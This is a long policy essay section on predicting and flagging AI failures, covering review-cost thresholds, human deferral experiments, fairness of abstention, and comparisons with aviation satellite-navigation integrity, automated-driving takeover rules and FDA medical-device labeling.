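Asking for better input works only if the predictor can tell a blurred photograph from a case that is hard to judge. Sometimes nobody can supply better input. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes an Australian study of a glaucoma detector in general practice, where staff failed to get usable eye images from a substantial proportion of participants.

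A warning is easy for the provider to give, but the forecast must be well calibrated because the user sees the probability and has to decide what to do.

### When a review is worth its cost

A provider that can put a price on failure can calculate which cases to review. If p is the failure forecast, C the cost of a failure and R the cost of a review, it should review a case when

p × C > R

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) traces the theory of when a system should abstain back to work published in 1970.

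In the 10,000-case example, suppose a failure costs 1,000 and a review costs 20, which puts the threshold at 2%. The predictor forecasts a 27% chance of failure for the 1,500 flagged cases and 1.2% for the other 8,500, so the provider should review only the flagged cases. Reviewing the rest would cost 170,000 and prevent at most 100,000 worth of failures.

| Policy | Total cost if reviewers catch every failure they see | Total cost if they catch half |
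|---|---|---|
| No review | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Review everything | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Review flagged cases | 130,000 | 330,000 |

With perfect reviewers, the last policy costs 30,000 for the reviews and 100,000 for the failures that the predictor missed. If the reviewers catch only half of the flagged failures, another 200 get through and the total rises to 330,000. The provider would pay the same with perfect reviewers and a much worse predictor, one whose 1,500 flags included only 200 of the 500 failures.

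Improving the reviewers' work may be cheaper than improving the predictor. Doubling the time they spend on each flagged case would cost another 30,000, which is worthwhile if it raises their catch rate by more than 7.5 percentage points. Reviewers can also spoil correct outputs. If they overturned 5% of the 1,100 correct outputs that were flagged by mistake, they would add 55 failures at a cost of 55,000.

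The formula assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only a share r, the provider should review a case when r × p × C > R, so the threshold rises to 4% for reviewers who catch half. The formula also assumes that forecasts are well calibrated. A case with a true risk of 3% but a forecast of 1% would go unreviewed. A provider that pays for reviews but not for its users' injuries has a reason to set C too low, so a regulator would probably have to set C or the threshold.

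### Showing people a confidence level

People need help judging when a model will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people judged language models from earlier exchanges and overestimated how well the models would do, especially when they were larger and the stakes were high. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason, which is that people deciding whether to delegate a task can't see every factor that matters, so they sort tasks into categories. A pharmacist might treat all dose questions alike even if the chatbot fails mainly on doses for children. A forecast for each question could separate the questions about children's doses from the rest.

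However, experiments suggest that showing people an AI's confidence has more effect on which answers they accept than on how good their decisions are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several. In one, people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions got no better because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. In another, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate.

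Explaining the uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. Average confidence was 5.78 on a seven-point scale both with an explanation of the uncertainty and with no explanation. How much people said they relied on the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

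People can also make too little use of good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. The experiment seems to have been small.

Mistakes were much rarer in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026), which studied teams of people and AI agents in a quiz competition. The players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and followed the AI into error in 1.7% of cases. But when a player and the AI disagreed, which is when a player most needs a reliable forecast, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance as a guide to whether it was right.

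### Handing over the uncertain cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a large test of handing uncertain cases to people. They paid participants to judge, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 1,500 people judged 30 statements each, and the researchers used the results to predict which division of labor would work best. They then tested five policies on about 2,000 other people.

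| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Under the best policy, people judged only the statements that the AI rated 33% to 69% likely to be true. This cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimates for these statements added almost nothing, so most of the gain came from choosing the right statements to hand over.

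In the hardest cases, where the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right only 62% of the time. They were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this overconfidence explains most of the participants' failure to follow good advice. An earlier study they cite found that professional radiologists judged their own information well but gave the AI's too little weight. Amateur and professional reviewers may therefore need different training.

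The researchers also calculated, without running a new experiment, the likely results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. People would still do better than the model on 13.9% of statements, but by so little that having them judge those statements would hardly improve on full automation. As models improve, human review will help only if the reviewers have knowledge or skills that the model lacks. A rule that always sends flagged cases to a person could become expensive without preventing many failures.

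### Too many flags, and false comfort without them

The cost formula tends to produce many false alarms. At a threshold of 2%, a reviewer will find nothing wrong in 49 of every 50 cases that barely qualify. Even in the 10,000-case example, where most flagged cases are well above the threshold, 73% of the flags are false. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a flag can lose its effect on behavior, depending on how often it appears and on the reviewers' training and workplace culture. This alert fatigue is plausible, but the paper did not test it.

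Research on visual search supports the worry indirectly. According to Pesenti and colleagues, people miss more targets when targets make up no more than 10% of what they see, including in simulated airport screening and in breast cancer screening. But in their own experiment, people did worse on the more common kind of image. In it, 226 people sorted 150 galaxy images, all of which a model had deferred, into smooth and non-smooth. Participants who saw equal numbers of each kind correctly classified about 72% of the smooth galaxies, while those who saw 90% smooth galaxies correctly classified only 62% of them, perhaps because a long run of identical answers made them doubt their own judgment.

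The participants were amateurs who received no feedback, so radiologists may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the reviewers' catch rate depends partly on which cases the predictor sends them. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A provider could also slip in cases whose answers it already knows, which would make the mix less uneven and let the provider measure the catch rate.

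Users may take the absence of a flag as a guarantee. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they think the benefits of failure prediction outweigh it. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The lost effort did little damage in this experiment. The chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI confidently rated false, and hardly changed on the others.

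The damage could be greater where users had been catching failures themselves. If they used to notice 30 of the 100 unflagged failures in the example and stop checking, the extra cost is 30,000, the same as the cost of all the reviews. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, advises against relying on an AI's all-clear alone to rule out significant findings, because a system can be right about most healthy patients and still miss subtle disease.

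### Tests with clinicians

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* examines a scheme close to the one in the 10,000-case example. The system reads retinal scans and recommends whether a patient with neovascular AMD, a common cause of sight loss, needs an injection. Under the scheme, it would make no recommendation when the estimated probability of an injection was between 20% and 80%, and people would review those scans instead.

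The rule deferred 89 of 412 examinations, including 36 of the 61 that the system got wrong. On the remaining 323 (78%), the failure rate was 7.7%, compared with 14.8% overall, but the system still missed about one in six patients who needed an injection. The analysis was exploratory and not randomized, and these figures don't measure how well people handled the deferred cases.

The strongest clinical evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomized 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. It also reduced the reading workload by 44.2% without significantly increasing false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, at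 follow-up, 12% fewer cancers had appeared between screenings with AI support, although the difference was not statistically significant.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the MASAI software sent scans with a low or intermediate risk of cancer to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The trial shows that software can direct radiologists' time well, but it did not test failure forecasts, because the software sorted scans by the risk of cancer, not by the chance that its own reading was wrong. If it rated a scan with cancer as low risk, only one radiologist would read that scan, whereas a good failure predictor would flag it for a second reader.

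Clinicians may also do nothing with a flag. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* includes a randomized trial of a program that searched health records for signs of dementia. The program alone didn't increase diagnostic assessments; 27.8% of patients received one with it and 29% without it. When the researchers combined it with patient-reported information, new diagnoses rose from 12.4% to 15.4%. The program flagged disease rather than AI errors, but a failure forecast could be just as ineffective if nobody has a clear next step.

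### Who bears the cost of refusal

Flagging can improve overall results while making them worse for some people. Suppose the 10,000 cases come from a majority group and a minority group, and the predictor is poor at recognizing failures in the minority group.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Flagged cases | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
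| Flagged failures | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Coverage | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Failure rate without flagging | 3.9% | 15% | 5% |
| Residual failure rate | 0.4% | 17.5% | 1.2% |

The minority gets less service and a higher failure rate on the cases that the system still handles, because the predictor flags the system's successes on that group more readily than its failures. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* showed that this can happen with real classifiers. A later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), explains that the risk arises when a model relies on misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. The accuracy gap between groups before any flagging strongly indicates how large it will be afterwards. The survey describes training the model to do well on its worst-served group before letting it abstain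 as a remedy.

Sargeant and colleagues examine how United Kingdom law applies to withholding uncertain predictions, using loan applications as an example. Models tend to be less certain about groups with sparse or unreliable credit records. If a lender withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers, applicants from those groups wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual officers. The researchers argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender could defend the rule as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but it would have to explain why a less harmful alternative would not work.

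One alternative is to show the uncertain prediction with a yellow flag. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally safer because every applicant goes through the same process. But an officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model predicted would repay. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favor already advantaged groups, and they leave open whether flags improve decisions. They suggest addressing any biased overrides that result with more informative warnings, training, or a duty to record the reasons for each override.

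The paper also mentions recalibrating the model and setting a separate threshold for each group. Neither would solve the problem for the minority in the table, because the predictor ranks that group's cases worse than chance. The provider would need a better predictor, which probably means grading many more cases from the minority.

The response to a flag also determines whether the flag helps or harms. Pesenti and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, which appeared in only 3.2% of the training scans. When the models deferred about a tenth of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. These patients may be better off if a radiologist reads the deferred scans promptly, but if the system only refuses to answer, many of the people who most need a diagnosis will not get one from it.

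## Failure warnings already required in satellite navigation and automated driving

Aviation authorities already require a satellite receiver guiding an aircraft toward a runway to estimate, moment by moment, whether it may be about to fail. The receiver calculates how wrong its position could be, and the rules bar the pilot from relying on it if the possible error is too large. Regulators apply a looser rule to cars that drive themselves on motorways, which must detect when they are reaching their limits and ask the driver to take over.

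### How a receiver bounds its own error

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. A faulty satellite clock or a disturbance in the upper atmosphere can distort those distances by many meters. To make GPS safe enough for landing aircraft, the United States runs the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) and the European Union runs a similar system called EGNOS. Both measure the errors at ground stations whose exact positions are known, then broadcast corrections with an estimate of each correction's uncertainty.

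According to the European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024), a satellite navigation receiver calculates a protection level, a distance that its true error should almost never exceed. It can't measure the error directly because that would require its true position. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the largest error allowed for the maneuver, the receiver declares the service unavailable for that maneuver.

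The danger is that the position error exceeds the alert limit and the system doesn't warn the user within a set number of seconds, called the time to alert. Engineers call the probability of this the integrity risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the maximum integrity risk for each type of operation.

| Operation | Maximum integrity risk | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
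|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight over an ocean | 1 in 10 million per hour | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 1 in 10 million per hour | 556 m | None | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 2 in 10 million per approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds |

### One approach to landing

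Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006), in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, give the formula for the vertical protection level (VPL) during an approach:

VPL = 5.33 × √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the distance to satellite i. The factor sᵢ is how far the calculated height moves when that distance is wrong by one meter, and it depends on where the satellites are in the sky. If the errors follow a bell curve, one in 10 million lies more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero. The formula covers ordinary noise, which accounts for half of the permitted two in 10 million. Faulty satellites and ground equipment account for the other half.

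*Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) describes a simulated case in which a receiver using eight satellites loses one that is low in the sky.

| | Eight satellites | Seven satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the vertical error | 6.25 m | 9.11 m |
| Vertical protection level | 33.3 m | 48.6 m |
| Approach with a 50 m limit | Available | Available |
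| Approach with a 35 m limit | Available | Unavailable |

On the approach with the 35 m limit, the pilot can descend to 200 feet (about 60 m) before having to see the runway. When the receiver loses the eighth satellite, the pilot can no longer rely on the receiver for that descent. The warning must come within six seconds, and the approach lasts about 150 seconds.

This amounts to a failure forecast with a threshold. If failure means a vertical error of more than 35 m, the same figures imply a probability of failure of about 1 in 50 million with eight satellites and 1 in 8,000 with seven. The receiver flags any probability above 1 in 10 million.

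The example also shows why WAAS has to check the signals from individual satellites as well as the position they produce. Suppose the distance to one of the other satellites is wrong by 25 m. With eight satellites, the calculated height is off by only about 4 m, which looks harmless next to a protection level of 33.3 m, but with seven, the same fault puts it off by 50 m.

### A limit for every approach

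The permitted risk applies to each approach separately. According to Walter and colleagues, excess protection for one aircraft can't justify less protection at an airport hundreds of miles away. This looks like a guarantee for every individual case, which Barber and others proved no test can provide without assumptions about the data.

Navigation engineers get around the problem by making assumptions and defending them. They imagine many users in the same place under the same conditions, and use physics to work out how the errors would vary among them. They list the threats, estimate how large and likely each one is, and collect data in the worst conditions, such as the peak of the 11-year solar cycle. Very large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, so the system has to broadcast generous uncertainties. A panel of experts then has to accept the model, because confirming a risk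 of one in 10 million by counting would take about 30 million approaches without a failure.

According to Walter and colleagues, engineers may also average a dangerous condition with safer ones if it is both rare and random. If they can predict or measure the condition, or if it keeps affecting the same users, it has to meet the limit by itself. For example, an airline that lands at the same airport at the same hour every day could repeatedly encounter the same bad arrangement of satellites.

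An article in GPS World about users outside aviation argues that average risk is the better basis for deciding whether an extra sensor is worth its cost. It adds that aviation has no single definition of the risk specific to one flight.

Proving that the warnings worked took years. In late 1999, concerns arose about the design of WAAS and how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to show it was safe. The FAA set up an expert panel, which changed several components over the next two years. *Future Flight Headwinds for WAAS*, published in 2000 by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes a complaint that this work was more than a year late and a primary cause of the program's delays. The FAA approved WAAS for safety-critical use in July 2003.

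### The cost of caution

The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) reports no case since August 2000 in which the error exceeded the protection level without a timely correction. In the last quarter of 2025, the protection level at every monitored site was nearly three times the error or more, even when the error was largest.

The system can be this cautious because its usual errors are much smaller than the limits. At sites in the 48 contiguous states, the vertical error stayed below 1.7 m at least 95% of the time, while the limit for the stricter approach is 35 m. Even with these large safety margins, that approach was available between 98.9% and 100% of the time at sites in those states and Alaska.

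The service becomes unavailable more often when conditions worsen. Solar activity and a magnetic storm in October 2023 made EGNOS unavailable for some aircraft approaches in parts of southern and northern Europe. The European Union reports no dangerous errors that occurred without a warning during these disturbances.

Regulators are more lenient about interruptions than about missed warnings, which is reasonable because a pilot who loses guidance can usually climb away and try again. ICAO's standard allows up to an 8-in-a-million chance of losing service in any 15 seconds of an approach. The commitment for EGNOS is only to keep that chance below 100 in a million in the core of its area, and below 500 in a million in most of the rest. ICAO still lets authorities use a system that falls short of the standard if they take precautions, such as barring airlines from planning flights that depend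 on satellite navigation alone.

Deliberate interference is a weakness of this approach. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes jamming and spoofing as a significant concern over the past decade. Jamming usually makes the service unavailable, which users can at least notice. Spoofing, the broadcasting of false satellite signals, could be worse because the protection-level formula covers only natural errors and equipment noise. A receiver that accepts a convincing false signal might calculate a small protection level around the wrong position.

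### When a car has to hand back control

Rules for automated driving begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system may drive itself, such as the type of road, the speed and the weather. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page from a service that tracks vehicle rules, the original version of January 2021 applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

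*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires an automated driving system to recognize every situation in which it has to return control, and then to issue a transition demand, an alert telling the driver to take over. According to an earlier version, any screen the driver is using for something else, such as a film, has to switch off at that moment.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk maneuver. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It has to wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the maneuver, except in a severe breakdown. When the car can predict a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds and another 160 m while braking, so it needs more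 than half a kilometer of notice.

This works for limits that the car can recognize, such as the end of the motorway or a broken sensor. But if a mattress has fallen from a truck and the software takes it for a shadow, the car is still within its approved domain and nothing triggers a demand. Even if regulators restrict a car to motorways in good weather, they can't list everything that might turn up there.

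On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for vehicles with no driver, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as Regulation 185. The forum also adopted a companion technical regulation that requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after release.

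Manufacturers have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft technical regulation did not set a single pass mark for performance. Such a mark would be hard to choose because a car can fail in many ways that don't share a unit of measurement.

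### Who is responsible after a takeover demand

The test in the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. The authorization must name those locations and circumstances, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a barristers' overview from 39 Essex Chambers.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the person at the controls while a car drives itself is the "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offense because of how the car drives. A company called the authorized self-driving entity is primarily responsible instead, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

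After a transition demand, the user-in-charge keeps this immunity for a transition period and must take control before it ends. If the period is ten seconds, for example, they are still immune if the car breaks the speed limit six seconds after the demand, but not if it does so after twelve seconds and they have done nothing.

The Act also protects a driver who takes over in a bad situation. Under the part on *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the driver isn't guilty of an offense that results from something the car did earlier, if they then drive as well as a careful and competent driver would. These rules cover driving offenses, not compensation for injuries. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marks some provisions as not in force.

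The British rule ties responsibility to a warning that specifies a required action and a deadline. A chatbot that shows the pharmacist an 8% chance of error specifies neither, so copying the British rule would mean deciding what the pharmacist must do and by when.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The table compares the two fields with three common uses of AI.

| | Aircraft position | Automated driving | Diagnosis | Hiring | General questions |
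|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurable kind of failure | Yes | No | Often, but late | Disputed | Sometimes |
| Model of what causes errors | Good | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Independent signals | Yes | Some | Some | Few | Few |
| Bounded domain | Yes | Yes, with open-ended events | Possible | Possible | No |
| Fallback | Climb and try again | Driver takes over, or car stops | Clinician, if available | Person decides | Refusal |

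Medical diagnosis is the AI use most similar to satellite navigation. A biopsy or a later scan can often show whether a program missed a tumor, but only in patients whom doctors follow up. A provider can also limit its product to adult chest X-rays from certain scanners. Physics explains why a blurred image causes mistakes, but no formula like the one for satellites predicts when a neural network will misread a sharp image.

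Independent checks are also harder to arrange for AI systems. EGNOS uses two processing chains, one checking the other, and Roturier and colleagues say the chains use ground stations from different manufacturers so that they don't share a fault. A doctor can use a biopsy as an independent check on a program's reading of a scan, but a second program reading the same scan may not be independent, because both may have learned from similar images.

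In hiring, people may disagree about what counts as a failure. If a program rejects an applicant, the employer never learns how that person would have done the job, and two managers may judge the same employee differently. But an employer can restrict the program to one type of job and usually has days to review a decision. A duty to hand doubtful applications to a person, like the one for cars, would therefore be more practical than a numerical limit on errors.

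Most of the conditions that make the navigation rule work are missing when people ask a chatbot general questions. A request for advice on a difficult letter, unlike the pharmacist's question, may have no correct answer. A provider can't list the conditions of use for a product people use for almost anything. Repeated answers from one chatbot aren't independent signals, since they can share a mistake.

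None of these AI uses is likely to allow as much caution as navigation does. WAAS can overstate its possible error many times over and still be available almost all the time. Language models cannot be that cautious and remain available, as the PredictaBoard results at strict error limits showed.

Walter and colleagues' rule on averaging doesn't depend on physics, so a regulator could still borrow it. The provider in the children's hospital example can usually tell when a case concerns a child, so the rule would not let it offset failures in children's cases with better results in adults' cases. It would have to meet the ceiling for children separately or stop offering them the service.

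## Medical device labels and review

An aircraft's satellite receiver has to estimate its own error on every approach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, instead relies mostly on evidence about groups of patients. Makers give users much of this evidence in the label, which here includes all the written and graphic material that comes with a device. The label describes the device's purpose, its performance overall and in subgroups, and its known limitations. This can help a hospital decide whether to use the device, but the label is the same for every patient, so it can't show which patients' results are most likely to be wrong.

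### What the FDA wants on the label

The FDA's most detailed recommendations for AI devices are in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Regulations already require a label with adequate directions for safe use, and the draft describes how makers of AI devices could comply. The draft's recommendations aren't binding.

To show what a maker might publish, the FDA described a hypothetical program that screens electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for "Disease X". The example defines Disease X as a heart wall at least 15 mm thick.

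| Information for users | The invented ECG program |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps health professionals screen patients over 22, but doesn't replace a diagnosis |
| Input | A ten-second recording from one of four compatible machines |
| Test data | 25,000 patients in five US health systems |
| Overall performance | Detects 84% of patients with the disease and clears 83% of those without it |
| Subgroups | Detection rates between 81.6% and 85.4%, by race, age, machine and hospital |
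| Known limitation | Only 10% of participants were under 40 |

The FDA suggests but does not require putting such facts in a model card, a short summary that includes the device's known biases and "failure modes". The card corresponds to the mildest version of the proposed requirement, a published list of weak areas.

In the example's test, the program was wrong about 4,200 of the 25,000 patients, or 16.8%. The FDA also has the maker report how often each kind of result is correct, which is more useful to a doctor. About 45% of positive results were wrong, compared with 4.6% of negative ones. These two rates are something like a failure predictor with only two possible forecasts. A 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with negative results would both be given a 4.6% chance of error, even if the program is much less reliable for one of them.

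Those two figures also depend on where doctors use the program. In the test, 20% of patients had the disease. In a clinic where only 5% have it, the same detection and clearance rates would make about 79% of positive results wrong, but a doctor reading the label would still expect 45%.

Subgroup figures can be very uncertain. The draft doesn't call for testing enough patients in a subgroup to get a statistically firm result unless the maker claims a particular level of performance for that subgroup. In the example, 325 people, or 1.3% of the sample, are American Indian or Alaska Native. If a fifth of them had the disease, the group's 81.6% detection rate is based on about 65 patients, and the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 90%.

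The FDA acknowledges that telling users about a serious risk, including poor performance in some groups, may not be enough to control it.

The FDA had not finalized the draft by October 2026. It had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is a top priority for fiscal 2027, as is a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

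### Uncertainty about the average and about the patient

The draft calls for a lot of information about uncertainty, but most of it concerns averages. For example, the ECG program's detection rate of 84% has a confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%. Testing more patients would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell whether a particular patient is one of the 16% whose disease the program misses.

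The FDA also recommends, where feasible, measuring how much a device's output changes when someone tests the same patient again, perhaps with a different operator or machine. These studies can expose an unstable device, but they don't compare its output with the correct answer, so a program that misreads a patient's ECG the same way every time would look perfectly precise.

Some recommendations come closer to a failure forecast. Makers should explain any calibration of the model's output, and the public summary of an authorized device should describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" where applicable. If users can turn quality indicators on or off, the maker should explain how. A maker could do all of this without showing anyone the probability of error for a particular patient.

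For a yes-or-no diagnosis, though, a well-calibrated probability of disease is already a failure forecast. If the invented ECG program put a patient's chance of having Disease X at 30% and reported that the disease was "not likely", the report would have a 30% chance of being wrong. The program shows users only the verdict, so they can't tell this patient from one with a 1% chance.

The draft also describes much of what a regulator would need to test a failure predictor. The maker sets the pass marks and the method of analysis before the study starts, hides the test data from the developers, and reports any differences between the version it tested and the version it sells. The maker also has to allow for chance. To pass, the ECG program needed a confidence interval with a lower end of at least 75% for the detection rate, and one with a lower end of at least 50% for the share of positive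 results that are correct. The FDA could add a maximum residual failure rate and a minimum coverage to such a study without creating a new kind of trial.

### When a device declines a case

The ECG program has a third possible output, an error message for recordings that fail its quality checks. The Australian glaucoma study described earlier found that unusable input can be common.

A quality check can also make a device look better than it is. The FDA imagines two phone apps, A and B, that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but A rejects more photographs as poor quality. Many of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases, so A appears more accurate.

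Suppose each app receives the same 1,000 photographs, and the model would misdiagnose 100 of them. If B accepts every photograph, its failure rate is 10%. If A rejects 150, including 45 that the model would have misdiagnosed, its failure rate on the remaining 850 is 6.5%. But A also rejects 105 photographs that the model would have diagnosed correctly.

The FDA recommends that makers check the share of cases rejected and recalculate the results as if the model had failed on every rejected case. In the ECG example, all 25,000 recordings in the results received a verdict. Suppose the quality checks had rejected another 2,500, a fifth of them from patients with the disease. Counting all of these as failures would lower the detection rate from 84% to 76% and the share of positive results that are correct from 55% to 44%, below the 50% minimum. Like a coverage floor, this calculation discourages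 makers from rejecting hard cases to improve their figures. But it also harshly penalizes a device whose rejected recordings really are unreadable.

A device can misread even a clear input, and quality checks don't catch those errors. All 4,200 errors in the ECG example came from recordings clear enough for the device to give a result. Withholding results when the model is unsure would catch some of these errors but probably not all, as with the retinal-scan system described earlier.

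Coleman (2026), in a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues that a device can make errors when a patient differs from those in its training data, and calls these errors a genuine threat to patient safety. Content Engine's *A Safety Proposal for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the proposed remedy, a voluntary scheme called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a physician uses a device, the scheme compares the patient's information with the device's training and test data. If the patient is an outlier, the physician gets an alert and can avoid the device, check its output another way or give it less weight.

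For the ECG program, such a scheme might turn the general note about patients under 40 into an alert about a particular 30-year-old. The alert is more useful than a label, but the scheme only detects unfamiliar input, so it would give no alert when the device misreads a typical patient.

### Updating a device under an approved plan

A failure predictor must be tested again whenever the system it describes changes. If every update also required a new application to the FDA, makers might put off useful improvements. The agency already has a way to avoid this, the predetermined change control plan. In its first application for authorization, the maker describes the changes it intends to make later. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

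The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA finalized its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a final version issued in August 2025, which also covers when a change still needs a new application.

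Suppose the maker of the ECG program wants it to work with a fifth brand of ECG machine. The plan could require a test on 5,000 new recordings from that machine, and allow the update only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the detection rate is still at least 75%. If the program had a failure predictor, the plan could also set limits on residual failures and coverage. The FDA would review the test once, and the maker would run it for each update.

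Such plans are harder to follow when the maker doesn't control the underlying model. A medical chatbot may use another company's language model, which that company can update without warning. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies build such devices and get them authorized, suggests repeating a standard test every night to detect these changes.

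### The FDA's risk grid for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

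There is little experience with such devices. After the paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc's device, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates behind it, which limits the ways the model can fail.

The paper proposes rating each function of a device on two scales. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels on the first scale: giving information without directing anyone to act, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second scale measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics reports some of the FDA's examples.

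| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose |
| Acting alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation doesn't lower its rating. A function may rate higher if it is used by patients, who are less able to spot a wrong answer. Answering the pharmacist's question about a maximum dose would probably count as advice with severe consequences, and giving the same answer to a patient might rate higher still.

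The FDA also counts excessive caution as a risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that sending too many people for care can cause unnecessary treatment and anxiety and, over time, reduce their trust in the device.

The grid gives each function one rating, so every question about chest pain would get the same rating, even if the device is far more likely to fail on some than on others. The scale of consequences corresponds roughly to C, how bad a failure would be, in the earlier rule for reviewing a case when p × C > R. Lenz compares the scale of independence to the probability of harm, since people have fewer chances to catch the errors of a more independent device. But that probability covers a whole function, and only a failure predictor would supply p for a single case.

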